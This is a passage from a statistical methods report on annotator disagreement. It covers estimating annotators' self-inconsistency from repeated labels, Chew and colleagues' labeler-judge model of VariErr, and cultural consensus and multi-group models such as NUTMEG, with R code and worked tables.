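In the table, removing flips also raises the score from 0.70 to 0.73. Nearly all of the fall from 1.00 comes from judging the classifier by individuals instead of the majority, and only about an eighth comes from situational noise. This breakdown depends on the estimated flip probabilities, which average 0.12. Gordon and colleagues note that many datasets contain repeats because projects ask some questions again as attention checks. If those repeats come soon after the original question, annotators may remember their answers, and the estimate of $p$ will be too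 low.

The researchers checked their method on 2,662 cases where someone had labelled the same comment at least three times, treating the person's most frequent answer as the primary label. They estimated $p$ at 0.112, close to the observed 0.101. The correction was less successful at recovering the score that these primary labels would give, closing 27 percent of the gap in accuracy and 36 percent of the gap in ROC AUC.

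They also acknowledge that a flip need not be a mistake. A fact checker who gives two different answers about one article may have focused on different parts of it each time and might accept either answer. The method still penalises a classifier for giving the less frequent answer.

### Estimating flips without repeats

For datasets without repeats, Gordon and colleagues use singular value decomposition, a method from recommender systems, to predict each annotator's label for each item from patterns in who gave which labels. Film services similarly predict a viewer's ratings from those of people with similar tastes. If the predictions always matched the primary labels, the share of wrong predictions would be exactly $p$.

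In place of the missing repeats, this method assumes that stable views follow patterns many annotators share. If one person has a settled but unusual view of a comment, the method is likely to predict the common answer and count that person's label as a flip. It can therefore classify differences in interpretation as noise.

Two datasets had repeats to compare with:

| Dataset | $p$ from repeats | $p$ from predicted labels |
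|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Adult content on web pages | 0.05 | 0.23 |

For adult content, the estimate without repeats is four times too high. The toxicity estimate looks better partly because the researchers measured prediction errors on the same labels they had used to fit the method. On held-out labels, the toxicity estimate was 0.22. The researchers chose the lower figure because it was closer to the estimate from repeats, but an analyst without repeats cannot make that comparison.

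*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) adapts the deconvolution by giving each annotator a separate noise rate, which it estimates with the EM algorithm. It treats the corrected result as one end of a range rather than a best estimate, which is a sensible way to report any noise estimate that doesn't come from repeated labels.

### Choosing items for the second round

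To estimate the noise rate for a whole dataset, an analyst should draw the repeated items at random. Choosing them by how much the same annotators disagreed the first time distorts the result, as *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025) shows. Three people scored 1,000 texts from 0 (objective) to 100 (subjective). Four months later, two of them rescored 250 of the texts. In 220 of these, an original score was more than 50 points from the average of the other two.

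The two annotators' new scores correlated at 0.58 and 0.42 with their own old scores, but at 0.68 with each other. In the first round, no pair of annotators had correlated above 0.24 on these texts. The selection of texts could produce this pattern even if the two annotators had not learned to agree with each other. Texts with very different first scores include many on which someone had a lapse, and those lapses do not recur. The new scores contain only ordinary noise, and their correlation of 0.68 is close to the 0.63 that the same two people reached on all 1,000 texts in the first round.

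Abercrombie and colleagues also selected items for disagreement, but they avoided this problem because they used other people's labels to select them. A project can do the same, or it can repeat a random sample and add difficult items that it analyses separately.

The number of repeats matters less for estimating situational noise than the number of annotators does for estimating annotator bias. If self-disagreement is 0.25, the 600 repeats in the pilot with 30 annotators would give an estimate of it to within about 3.5 percentage points, and of the flip probability to within about 2.5. These margins may be slightly wider because each annotator supplies 20 of the repeats.

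### The interval, memory and a constant task

Harvey and colleagues note that there is no agreed practice on how long to wait between rounds of labeling. Of the 56 papers that Abercrombie and colleagues found, 15 did not give enough information to determine the interval, and most of the others repeated items within the same session. In two earlier studies that Abercrombie and colleagues cite, consistency fell as the interval grew. One study compared intervals of a few minutes and a few days, and the other found a steady decline from one week to a month.

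Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, repeated hate speech labelling at intervals of two to eight weeks. Self-agreement averaged 74.5 percent and did not decline further after two weeks. They suggest that two weeks may be enough, but they had few data points. The study that found a steady decline up to a month suggests a longer wait. The Estonian annotators still recognised some texts after four months but did not remember their scores.

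The task should otherwise stay the same between labeling rounds. *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (Bible, Qi and Toyoura, 2026) reports that the annotator who supplied its reference labels for webcam images of Mount Fuji changed 54 percent of the labels on 232 images between May and August 2025. In May, the annotator had used only four grades of visibility. In August, 71 of the images received none of these grades, probably because the annotator could now also mark images as unusable. If so, those 71 images account for more than half of the changes, and the annotator changed only about a third of the labels on the other 161.

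Layout can have a similar effect. In an experiment reported in *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), annotators found offensive language in 40.0 percent of tweets when the questions on offensive language and hate speech shared a screen, but in 33.8 percent in another version. If a project changed the layout between rounds, the analyst would mistake some of this effect for situational noise.

The order of items varies from one occasion to another in ordinary work, and it can affect labels. An Estonian annotator reported that after several subjective texts in a row, they began to look for signs of objectivity and scored the next texts lower. Shuffling the items in each round includes such effects in the measured situational noise. Keeping the same order in both rounds would repeat these effects and make annotators look more consistent than they are.

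### Telling learning from lapses

Some annotators change their labels because they have learned something or moved their threshold. If the changes are only flips around a fixed primary label, they should go in both directions about equally often. McNemar's test compares the number of changes from "yes" to "no" with the number from "no" to "yes".

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) used this test on two people who labelled examples of antithesis in research papers, with 80 hidden repeats each. One gave the same label both times in 61 cases and the other in 67. The first switched to "annoying" three times and away from it four times, and the second switched to it twice and never away. Neither result indicates drift, but the test had almost no power to find any. Two changes can't give a p-value below 0.5, and getting below 0.05 takes at least six changes, even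 if all go in the same direction. The second person's rate of "annoying" labels for one group of papers did rise, from 5.6 percent in the first batch to 10.0 percent in the second, which the person labelled on a different day. When items are labelled in random order, comparing label rates over time can therefore reveal drift that a small set of repeats misses.

One annotator in the 2023 hate-speech study agreed with their own earlier labels only 20 percent of the time. Random flipping cannot explain this, since even coin tosses would agree half the time. The annotator had passed all the attention checks, which used clear examples of hate speech, so a large change in their threshold is one possible explanation. The other 21 annotators had an average self-agreement of about 77 percent. Analysts should look for such cases before averaging, because the formula for $p$ has no solution when self-disagreement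 exceeds 0.5.

Practice can also change labels in a consistent direction. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) had 25 people label techniques of social influence in 30 dialogues each, then about 175 others over two weeks, and then the original 30 again. For each technique, annotators kept an average of 65 percent of their labels. The total number of labels hardly changed, from 1,821 to 1,816, but the number of "labeling" labels rose 46 percent and the number of "liking" labels fell 25 percent. Annotators most often replaced "liking" with "labeling". If their views had stayed fixed, lapses would not have shifted the totals this way.

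Markiewicz and colleagues interpret the changes as growing competence. They found that language models did slightly better with examples from the second round than from the first. With 30 examples, the overlap between a model's answers and the annotators' labels rose from 0.521 to 0.536. But the same annotators had given those reference labels between the two rounds, after a session that answered questions about the task. The second-round labels may match the reference labels better because both follow the same revised standard, whether or not that standard is more accurate. Agreement between annotators rose only slightly, from an alpha of 0.319 to 0.327.

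When experts label a text again, they can change most of the labels in a systematic way, even if they designed the categories themselves. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one such reader divided three Sumerian myths into segments three times, five weeks to ten months apart, and assigned each segment one of seven functions, such as "disruption" or "return". The boundaries were fairly stable, with kappas of 0.47 to 0.73, but the functions had kappas of only 0.17 to 0.29. In two of the myths, the reader tended to assign the same functions in the same order, but one segment earlier or later. The flip formula would count each relabelled line as a separate lapse, although a single decision about where a function begins can change many lines. For such data, an analyst should count changed decisions rather than changed lines.

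Annotators can be consistent with themselves even on subjective tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, annotators often disagreed with each other about how similar two responses were, but their own repeated ratings differed by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale. Coarser categories can also improve stability. When the annotator's visibility grades for Mount Fuji were reduced to good or poor, 89 percent of the images graded both times stayed in the same category.

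A third round helps separate learning from lapses. If annotators only lapse, any two rounds should differ by the same amount. If their standards move steadily, the first and third rounds should differ most. If they learn early and then settle, the second and third should differ least, and the analyst can estimate the flip probability from those two rounds alone.

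## Reading the type of truth from who accepts whose labels

Repeated labels can show that an annotator holds a steady view of an item, but not whether other annotators would accept that view. Annotators have to judge each other's labels to show that, as they did in VariErr. Chew and colleagues use those judgments to diagnose a task's regime, meaning whether one shared truth or several individual truths describe it better.

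### The labeler-judge model

The data have one row per verdict, coded 1 if the judge accepted the label and 0 if not. If $p_{ijk}$ is the probability that judge $k$ accepts labeler $i$'s label for item $j$, the model is

$$\log\frac{p_{ijk}}{1-p_{ijk}} = \alpha + t_j + l_i + s_k + r_{ik}$$

Items whose labels nearly everyone accepts have a high $t_j$. Labelers whose labels do well with all judges have a high $l_i$. Lenient judges have a high $s_k$ and severe judges a low one. The pair effect $r_{ik}$ is high when judge $k$ accepts labeler $i$'s labels more often than the other terms predict. All four are random intercepts, so an analyst could fit the model in R with:

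```
glmer(accept ~ 1 + (1 | item) + (1 | labeler) + (1 | judge) +
      (1 | labeler:judge),
      family = binomial, data = verdicts)
```

Suppose a judge accepts 80 percent of all labels but 95 percent of those from one labeler, whose labels do no better than average with other judges. Leniency can't explain the higher rate, because the judge isn't as lenient with other labelers. Label quality can't explain it either, because better labels would also do better with other judges. Chew and colleagues call this relational alignment and take it as a sign that two people interpret items in the same way.

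Psychologists use a similar model, the social relations model, for groups whose members rate one another. David Kenny and Larry La Voie developed it in the late 1970s. *Estimating the reliability of round‐robin judgments with social relations confirmatory factor analyses* (Nestler, Lüdtke and Robitzsch, 2026) illustrates it with people who rate how nervous the others in their group seem. Some people rate everyone as nervous, some seem nervous to everyone, and some ratings reflect one person's particular view of another. With a single rating per pair, researchers can't separate that view from measurement error. In VariErr they can, because each judge saw hundreds of labels from each labeler.

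### The expected profiles and the VariErr result

Under shared truth, Chew and colleagues expect the item variance to be much larger than the labeler, judge and pair variances, because some items confuse everyone but annotators are otherwise interchangeable. Under individual truth, they expect the labeler and pair variances to be much larger than the item variance, though they don't say how much larger. In the text they also count judge variance as a sign of individual truth, but they leave it out of their formula for that profile.

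They fitted the model to 7,710 verdicts from VariErr. An average judge accepts an average label about 90 percent of the time. The last column shows how this rate changes for an item, judge, labeler or pair one standard deviation below or above average.

| Source | Variance | Share on the log-odds scale | Acceptance, one standard deviation below and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 0.94 | 17% | 78% and 96% |
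| Judges | 1.16 | 21% | 76% and 97% |
| Labelers | 0.02 | 0.4% | 89% and 92% |
| Labeler-judge pairs | 0.23 | 4% | 86% and 94% |
| Residual (fixed at 3.29) | 3.29 | 58% | – |

Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truth describes VariErr better, because judges differ persistently in what they accept and some pairs align more than others. They call this "the hallmark of human label variation", and also cite the large annotator variance in their regression on self-rejected labels.

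The result matches neither profile by their own criteria, and which one it resembles more depends on what the judge variance means. Shared truth requires item variance to dominate, but judge variance is larger. Individual truth requires the labeler and pair variances to dominate, but they total 0.25, about a quarter of the item variance. If judge variance also counts towards individual truth, the total is 1.41 against 0.94 for items, which is larger but hardly "much larger". If judge variance is only severity and the analyst sets it aside, items have four times the variance of the next largest source, and VariErr looks more like a task with a shared truth.

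### Severe judges and dissenting judges

A judge who rejects many labels may set a high bar for what makes sense, or may interpret the items differently from everyone else. If the judge is only strict, others can accept the judge's own labels as often as anyone's, but if the judge interprets the items differently, others should reject many of those labels because they disagree with the interpretations behind them.

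The next table shows this for five invented situations, each with four annotators who judge all the labels, including their own. In situations where the annotators' readings differ, they differ on half of the items. A judge accepts 95 percent of labels that match the judge's own reading and 15 percent of those that don't.

| Situation | Items | Labelers | Judges | Pairs of different people | Own labels |
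|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared truth, half the items hard | 95% or 55% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Shared truth, one severe judge | 80% | 80% | 85%; severe judge 65% | 85% or 65%, depending on the judge | 85%; severe judge 65% |
| Two lasting camps of two | 95% or 55% | 75% | 75% | 95% within a camp, 55% between camps | 95% |
| Camps of two that change from item to item | 95% or 55% | 75% | 75% | 68% | 95% |
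| One lasting dissenter | 95% or 65% | 85%; dissenter 65% | 85%; dissenter 65% | 95% without the dissenter, 55% with | 95% |

The dissenter and the severe judge accept equally few labels, but other annotators accept fewer of the dissenter's labels. In VariErr, the four annotators differed greatly in how readily they accepted labels (judge variance 1.16) but hardly at all in how readily others accepted theirs (labeler variance 0.02). Most of the judge variance is therefore probably due to severity. On the item about Tommy and the picture, for example, Weber-Genzel and colleagues show that annotator 4 rejected all five explanations, including their own, while annotator 3 accepted all five.

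Labeler variance is also a doubtful sign of individual truth. Neither kind of camp in the table produces it, and one careless labeler would produce a lot of it even under a shared truth, because every judge would reject more of that person's labels.

Severity probably also explains the large annotator variance in that individual-truth regression, where labeler and judge are the same person. If a person's effects as a labeler and as a judge are unrelated, the labeler-judge model predicts that the variance in self-acceptance between annotators will be the sum of three variances: 0.02 + 1.16 + 0.23 = 1.41. The individual-truth regression's estimate is also 1.41. The exact match is luck, and both models use the same self-judgments, so they are not independent evidence. But judge variance makes up more than four fifths of the sum, and labeler variance about 1 percent. Most of the apparent difference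 in how well annotators label is therefore probably a difference in how strictly they review labels.

### What the pair variance contains

In four of the 16 labeler-judge pairs, people judge their own labels. The social relations model normally leaves such pairs out. *A Dyadic IRT Model* (Gin, Sim and colleagues, 2019) adds item difficulty to the social relations model, which makes it close to the model of Chew and colleagues, but it includes only the $n(n-1)$ pairs of different people, or 12 for a group of four. If annotators favour their own labels, most of that preference can only appear as pair variance in the model of Chew and colleagues.

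A moderate preference for one's own labels would produce all of the pair variance. Suppose every judge's log-odds of acceptance are higher by $\Delta$ for their own labels, and pairs do not differ in any other way. Subtracting the row and column effects from the four-by-four grid of pairs leaves $3\Delta/4$ in each of the four self-judging cells and $-\Delta/4$ in each of the other twelve. The squares add up to $3\Delta^2$. Dividing by 9, the number of deviations that can vary freely, gives a pair variance of $\Delta^2/3$. A $\Delta$ of 0.83 therefore gives a variance of 0.23, and it multiplies a judge's odds of accepting their own label by 2.3.

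Annotators' actual preference for their own labels may be somewhat weaker. They accepted 88.6 percent of their own labels. Averaging over the random effects in the fitted model suggests that they accepted about 84 percent of all labels, and so about 83 percent of other people's. That gap would account for roughly half of the pair variance, but if the 84 percent is off by two points, the share could be anything from about a fifth to all of it. The data are public, so anyone could settle this by refitting the model without the self-judgments.

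The rest of the pair variance might come from lasting camps, but the labels show no sign of two camps of two. Weber-Genzel and colleagues report Cohen's kappa for each pair of annotators before validation, and the values lie between 0.31 and 0.42. If there were two camps, the two pairs within camps would agree more than the four pairs between them. Four people can form two pairs in three ways:

| Possible camps | Kappa within each camp | Average |
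|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2; 3 and 4 | 0.40; 0.34 | 0.37 |
| 1 and 3; 2 and 4 | 0.42; 0.31 | 0.365 |
| 1 and 4; 2 and 3 | 0.37; 0.36 | 0.365 |

No division stands out.

A small pair variance would not rule out individual truth either. Chew and colleagues treat the pair effect as a measure of interpretive difference, but an interpretive difference $\delta_{ij}$ belongs to one annotator and one item, while a pair effect belongs to two annotators and is the same for every item. If people divide one way over one sentence and another way over the next, all pairs of different people accept each other's labels equally often, as in the row with changing camps. With self-judgments removed, the pair variance is then zero, even though every disagreement is a difference in interpretation. Those differences appear in the item variance and the residual instead.

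### Item variance and self-judgments

The item variance is ambiguous for the same reason. Chew and colleagues interpret it as shared difficulty, but the item averages in the table are identical for hard items and for both kinds of camp. When an item divides annotators, both sides make rejections, so its overall acceptance falls just as it would if it confused everyone.

Annotators should doubt their own labels as well as other people's when an item confuses everyone, but stand by their own and reject other people's when it merely divides them. In VariErr, the item variance is 0.94 across all verdicts but zero in the regression on self-rejections. With so few self-rejections, a small item effect may have gone undetected, but probably not one as large as 0.94. Items therefore seem to differ mainly in how often annotators reject each other's labels.

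This contrast is better evidence for individual truth than the pair variance is. But it could also arise under a shared truth, if annotators who misread an item misread it again at review and only their peers notice the error.

### What else is known about the four annotators

Chew and colleagues anticipate part of this criticism. They expect most tasks to be hybrids, in which some items confuse everyone and others allow several coherent readings. VariErr's mixed profile fits that description, but so would most other results, because there is no threshold for "much larger". They also call the diagnostic "evidence toward, not a proof of" human label variation. Two annotators may align because both rely on a shortcut, such as counting the words two sentences share, or because they had the same training. Groups may also form because some annotators are experts and others are novices.

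Other studies of the same four people confirm that they have stable habits. For *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a trained annotator sorted VariErr's explanations into eight kinds of reasoning. One of the four people pointed to missing information in 44 percent of their explanations. Another made inferences from background knowledge in 30 percent, compared with 12 and 14 percent for two of the others. Across the four, the share of neutral labels ranged from 44 to nearly 60 percent.

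These habits could reflect different understandings of the sentences or of the labels. In an example from Hong and colleagues, two annotators both noted that the first sentence doesn't mention something, but one chose neutral and the other chose contradiction. They seem to agree about the text but disagree about what a contradiction is, which a sentence in the guidelines could resolve.

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, trained a program to recognise which annotator had written a label and explanation. It was right 57 percent of the time for a single example, compared with 25 percent for guessing, and 96 percent of the time when it averaged 50 examples from one person. But people who hold the same view of what is true can still differ recognisably in how long their explanations are or how often they quote the text.

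Predicting the labels themselves would be more direct evidence. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, report a competition in which systems predicted each VariErr annotator's labels. Always guessing the most common label gave an error rate of 0.345, and the best system reached 0.124. The three top-ranked systems all used the annotators' explanations, which can reveal the label. Two systems that relied on annotators' backgrounds, identities or past behaviour scored 0.343 and 0.345, about the same as always guessing the most common label.

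### A stronger version of the test

A better study needs more annotators, mainly because a camp of two in a group of four contains only one pair. Even in the best case, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.4 to 16 for VariErr's judge variance and from about 0.11 to 0.77 for its pair variance. Nestler and colleagues note that their own method for such data performed less well in simulations with only a few small groups, such as 15 groups of five, and VariErr has only one group of four.

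If 30 annotators each labelled the same 100 items with explanations, and five randomly chosen peers judged each label, the study would produce 15,000 verdicts, or about 17 for each of the 870 directed pairs. Weber-Genzel and colleagues' annotators each spent about 15 hours on 1,933 verdicts, or 28 seconds per verdict. At that pace, each of the 30 would need about four hours for judging, plus about five for labelling. A pair variance of 0.23 would have a margin of error of roughly 0.06, but the judge variance would still be uncertain by a factor of nearly two.

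The analyst should fit the model to the peer verdicts alone:

```
glmer(accept ~ 1 + (1 | item) + (1 | explanation) +
      (1 | item:judge) + (1 | labeler) + (1 | judge) +
      (1 | labeler:judge),
      family = binomial, data = peer_verdicts)
```

The `explanation` term accounts for the effect of a badly written explanation that all its judges reject. The `item:judge` term covers cases like annotator 4's, where one judge rejects everything on one item. Annotators should also judge their own labels, but the analyst should model those verdicts separately and compare the item variances in the two models. Each variance needs an interval that allows for a long upper tail.

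If pair variance remains, the analyst can check whether the pair effects are mutual. Kenny describes dyadic reciprocity as the case where John especially likes James and James especially likes John. Two annotators who share a way of reading should accept each other's labels unusually often. If only one of them does, a shared reading is a less likely explanation. Chew and colleagues model the two directions as unrelated, but Gin and colleagues estimate the correlation between them. In speed-dating data, Gin and colleagues found mutual attraction that the individuals' general traits could not explain.

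Chen and colleagues tested their annotators' writing habits by shuffling the annotators' names within each item thousands of times, and a similar test works for labeler-judge pairs. For each judge and item, the analyst keeps the verdicts but shuffles the labelers' names. This preserves severity and item effects but removes any link between particular labelers and judges. If the pair variance in the real data is no larger than in most of the shuffles, there is no evidence of relational alignment.

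Before interpreting the real variances, the analyst should also simulate verdicts for each situation in the table of invented examples, using the study's own numbers of annotators and items, and fit the same model to them. The simulations should include severe judges under a shared truth and camps that change from item to item, because the original profiles are most likely to misclassify these cases. The simulations would also provide a numerical threshold to replace "much larger", and the analyst should fix it before looking at the results.

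## Testing for one shared set of answers or several

Chew and colleagues' labeler-judge diagnostic requires annotators to review each other's labels, which few projects have them do. Other tests need only ordinary labels, as long as annotators overlap on enough items. They check whether one answer key (a list of correct labels for all the items) explains the labels, or whether different groups of annotators follow different keys. "Several truths" has a narrower meaning in these tests than in Chew and colleagues' equations. A difference in interpretation counts as a separate truth only if a group shares it, and an individual's departure from the group counts as error.

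### Cultural consensus theory

Anthropologists often question people about their culture without knowing the right answers or which people know them. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, developed cultural consensus theory for this problem. The theory assumes that all annotators share one set of correct answers. Annotator $i$ has competence $c_i$, the probability of knowing the correct label, and otherwise picks one of $L$ options at random. For yes-or-no labels, this is a simple case of Dawid and Skene's model, and a competence of 0.8 gives an accuracy of 0.9.

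Two annotators always agree when both know the answer. If at least one of them guesses, they agree with probability $1/L$. The share of items on which annotators $i$ and $k$ agree is therefore

$$A_{ik} = c_i c_k + \frac{1-c_i c_k}{L}$$

and solving for the product gives their agreement corrected for chance:

$$c_i c_k = \frac{L A_{ik} - 1}{L-1}$$

With two options, 80 percent agreement becomes 0.6 and 50 percent becomes 0.

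The analyst puts the corrected values in a matrix with one row and one column per annotator. If there is one answer key, a single set of annotator competences should reproduce the whole matrix. The first eigenvalue measures how much of the matrix the best single set of annotator scores can reproduce, and the second measures how much the next best set adds. Romney and colleagues accept a single key if the first set of scores is all positive and its eigenvalue is "several times" the second. Later researchers settled on a ratio of at least 3.

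Romney and colleagues tested the method on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false questions. The first two eigenvalues were 13.95 and 2.71, a ratio of 5.1. Competences estimated from agreement alone correlated at 0.93 with those calculated from the real answers, and the inferred key was right on 39 questions. It wrongly marked as true the statement that Burton is the last name of the star of *Spartacus*, which most of the students believed. A high ratio is evidence that people share a key, but the key can still contain mistakes.

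Romney and colleagues also reanalysed interviews about 27 diseases in Guatemala. When people said which diseases were contagious, the first factor explained 69 percent of the variance and the second 8 percent. When they said which diseases needed hot or cold medicines, the figures were 23 and 20 percent, and 11 people had negative scores on the first factor. They concluded that people shared beliefs about contagion but had no coherent shared beliefs about hot and cold remedies.

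### Two groups of three

Suppose six annotators give yes-or-no labels and form two groups of three. Corrected agreement is 0.6 within each group and 0.2 between the groups. The diagonal entries of the agreement matrix, which pair each annotator with themselves, are also 0.6 because the method estimates them from the other entries.

Suppose six annotators form two groups of three, with agreement of 0.6 within each group and 0.2 between them. Giving all six the same score yields an eigenvalue of 3 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.2 = 2.4, and giving the two groups opposite scores yields 3 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.2 = 1.2. The ratio is 2, which is too low for a single answer key under the rule. If agreement between the groups rises to 0.5, the eigenvalues become 3.3 and 0.3, and their ratio of 11 is well above the threshold.

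| Corrected agreement between groups | First two eigenvalues | Ratio | Items on which the groups' keys differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.4 and 1.2 | 2 | 1 in 3 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 and 0.3 | 11 | 1 in 12 |
| −0.6 | 3.6 and 0 | No limit | All |

The last column follows from the model. If the keys match on a share $s$ of the items, agreement between the groups is $2s-1$ times the agreement within them. For two equal groups with the same competence, the ratio is $s/(1-s)$ when $s$ is above one half. A ratio of 3 corresponds to keys that differ on a quarter of the items, and even a ratio of 11 is compatible with keys that differ on one item in twelve.

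In the last row, the groups give opposite answers to every item. The ratio is very large, but half the annotators have negative scores. Mueller and Veinott (2008), in *Cultural Mixture Modeling*, found nearly this pattern in 19 US Senate votes. The first eigenvalue was 25 times the second, yet more than half the senators had negative scores. An analyst who looked only at the ratio would wrongly conclude that Democrats and Republicans share one set of beliefs.

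*Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) applies the theory to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. It discards the sign of each respondent's score and uses the absolute value as that person's competence. By that measure, senators from both parties would appear highly competent in the same culture.

The ratio also depends on what the software puts on the matrix's diagonal. If it puts 1 there, as in an ordinary correlation matrix, every eigenvalue in the example rises by 0.4, and the ratio falls from 11 to 5.3.

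### Why 3 is only a rough guide

Tasks with one factual answer per question can fail the test. McCoy and Prelec (2017), in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, report ratios for eight sets of answers:

| Question | Respondents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Is this city the state's capital? | Three groups, at MIT and Princeton | 2.76, 2.62 and 3.32 |
| Is this trivia statement true? | Online workers | 2.81 |
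| Does this artwork cost over $30,000? | MIT students | 2.7 |
| Does this artwork cost over $30,000? | Art professionals | 8.92 |
| Is this skin lesion malignant? | Two groups of dermatologists | 10.26 and 6.73 |

Four of the eight datasets fall short of the traditional standard, although the paper states that most exceed it. The students and the art professionals answered the same question about the same artworks, so the gap between 2.7 and 8.92 probably reflects a difference in knowledge rather than in the number of shared sets of answers.

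This happens because people who guess more agree less, which lowers the first eigenvalue, while chance agreement between pairs keeps the second one up. The 41 students knew about half of the answers on average. By a rough calculation, if they had known 40 percent, the ratio would have dropped from 5.1 to about 3 with the same key. Instead of using a fixed cutoff, an analyst can simulate labels from the fitted one-key model, with the same annotators and items, and check how often the simulated ratio is as low as the real one.

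The opposite mistake is more likely when one group is small. Suppose 20 percent of annotators follow a key that matches the majority's on only half the items, as coin tosses would. If everyone is equally competent, the eigenvalues are proportional to the group sizes, so their ratio is 80/20, or 4. If the keys match on 60 percent of the items, the ratio is slightly higher, and the minority's scores are positive but only about a quarter of the majority's, so the minority looks like a few weak annotators.

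*Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) uses the ratio of 3 as a threshold for panels of four personas. A language model plays the personas to represent a country's views on moral dilemmas. All 20 panels passed with both models tested, and the median ratio for the smaller model was 23. This is good evidence that the four views on a panel are not unrelated, which is what the test was meant to check. But a panel split into two pairs that disagreed with each other on one dilemma in 24 would also have a ratio of 23.

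VariErr passes the test even more easily. Weber-Genzel and colleagues' kappas for the six pairs of annotators are already corrected for chance, though in a slightly different way. Competences of 0.68, 0.58, 0.62 and 0.54 reproduce all six kappas to within 0.005, which puts the ratio well above 100. By this rule VariErr has one answer key, whereas Chew and colleagues concluded that individual truth describes it better. Both results can be right, because the eigenvalue test, like the pair variance, does not detect camps that change from item to item.

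The test also needs pairs of annotators who share many items. With 40 shared items and 80 percent agreement, a corrected value of 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.13. In many crowdsourced datasets, most pairs share no items.

### Discovering groups from the labels

Multiple-consensus models estimate several keys and sort annotators into groups at the same time. Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014), in *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses*, give a version for numerical ratings. In this report's notation, annotator $i$ rates item $j$ as

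$$Y_{ij} = a_i\left(T_{g(i)\,j} + \epsilon_{ij}\right) + b_i$$

where $g(i)$ is the annotator's group and $T_{g(i)\,j}$ is that group's correct value for the item. The error $\epsilon_{ij}$ is larger for less competent annotators and harder items. The shift $b_i$ plays the part of severity, and $a_i$ describes whether someone spreads ratings across the scale or bunches them together.

The analyst fits the model with one key, then two, and so on, each time simulating new ratings and comparing their eigenvalues with those of the real data. Anders and colleagues recommend the smallest number of keys that reproduces the real pattern. In a simulation with 30 items and three groups of 20 annotators, this procedure yielded three keys and put everyone in the right group. However, the simulated annotators followed the model exactly, which real annotators won't do. The researchers also warn that similar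 keys and small groups may not produce extra factors, as in the example of the 20 percent minority.

*Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2023) uses a model that learns the number of groups. The model also predicts each group's answers from a neural network's representation of the item, so it can make these predictions for items nobody has seen.

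Mueller and Veinott choose the number of groups with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. For the Senate votes, it selected four groups. The model had no information about parties, but two groups were all Republicans, one was all Democrats, and the fourth had 14 Democrats, an independent and one Republican. The groups also showed divisions within each party, which party membership alone would not have shown.

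Their result for the Guatemalan hot-cold data is harder to interpret. BIC favoured two groups, which gave similar answers for 13 diseases and different answers for 14. On those 14, one group tended to prescribe hot remedies for contagious diseases (a correlation of 0.79), and the other tended to do the opposite (−0.85). The second correlation adds little, because groups that disagree on a yes-or-no question must lean in opposite directions. The first is real evidence, because the model formed the groups without using the answers about contagion.

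But Romney and colleagues had already looked for a separate culture among the 12 people with positive scores and found no single answer key there either. The first two factors explained 24 and 22 percent of the variance. Mueller and Veinott's model gives each group its own proportion of "hot" answers for each disease, and that proportion can be close to one half. Two groups can therefore have a better BIC than one even if the members of each group agree only loosely. The data support a real division in how people think about remedies, but not two well-defined answer keys.

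### Groups known in advance

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) gives each item one correct label per group, using groups that the analyst supplies, such as age bands or genders. Annotator $i$ gives their group's correct label with probability $\theta_i$ and otherwise picks a label according to a personal habit, such as usually answering "yes". NUTMEG extends MACE, a 2013 model that estimates annotators' competence in much the same way but gives each item a single correct label.

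Ivey and colleagues simulated 150 annotators, four fifths of them in a majority group. Each of the 500 items received five labels. They varied how often the groups disagreed and how often annotators labelled at random. As disagreement increased, MACE, Dawid-Skene and majority vote recovered the majority's labels but lost the minority's, while NUTMEG recovered most of both. NUTMEG's estimates of annotator competence correlated with the true values at 0.81 on average, compared with 0.58 for MACE. A model that assumes one true answer per item can therefore rate a good annotator from a minority group as a bad one.

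In a second simulation, the groups disagreed on 20 percent of the items and annotators labelled at random 10 percent of the time. The table shows how often NUTMEG found the minority's correct label:

| Labels per item | Minority is 10% of annotators | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 9 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 15 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The paper doesn't give the baseline needed to judge these figures. The two groups had the same correct label on 80 percent of the items, so an analyst who gave the minority the majority's label would be right about 80 percent of the time. With three labels per item and a minority of 10 or 20 percent, or five labels and a minority of 10 percent, NUTMEG's labels for the minority are less accurate than this baseline.

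One reason is missing data. With five labels per item and a minority of 20 percent, about a third of the items have no label from the minority, and NUTMEG has to estimate the minority's answer from other items. Nothing in the model favors agreement between groups either, so if the only minority annotator on an item makes a slip, the model may treat it as the minority's view. Ivey and colleagues found that NUTMEG overestimates disagreement when the true rate is close to zero. An analyst who runs it on a task with one shared truth will therefore still find some apparent differences between groups, which are not evidence of several truths.

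To test on real labels, Ivey and colleagues converted the politeness and offensiveness ratings in POPQUORN to yes or no. They trained a language model to predict each group's labels and compared its predictions with the labels of annotators who had not contributed to the training data. For politeness, training on NUTMEG's labels gave better predictions than training on the raw labels or on those produced by majority vote or MACE when the groups were based on age, education or gender, but not race. For offensiveness, no method was significantly better than any other.

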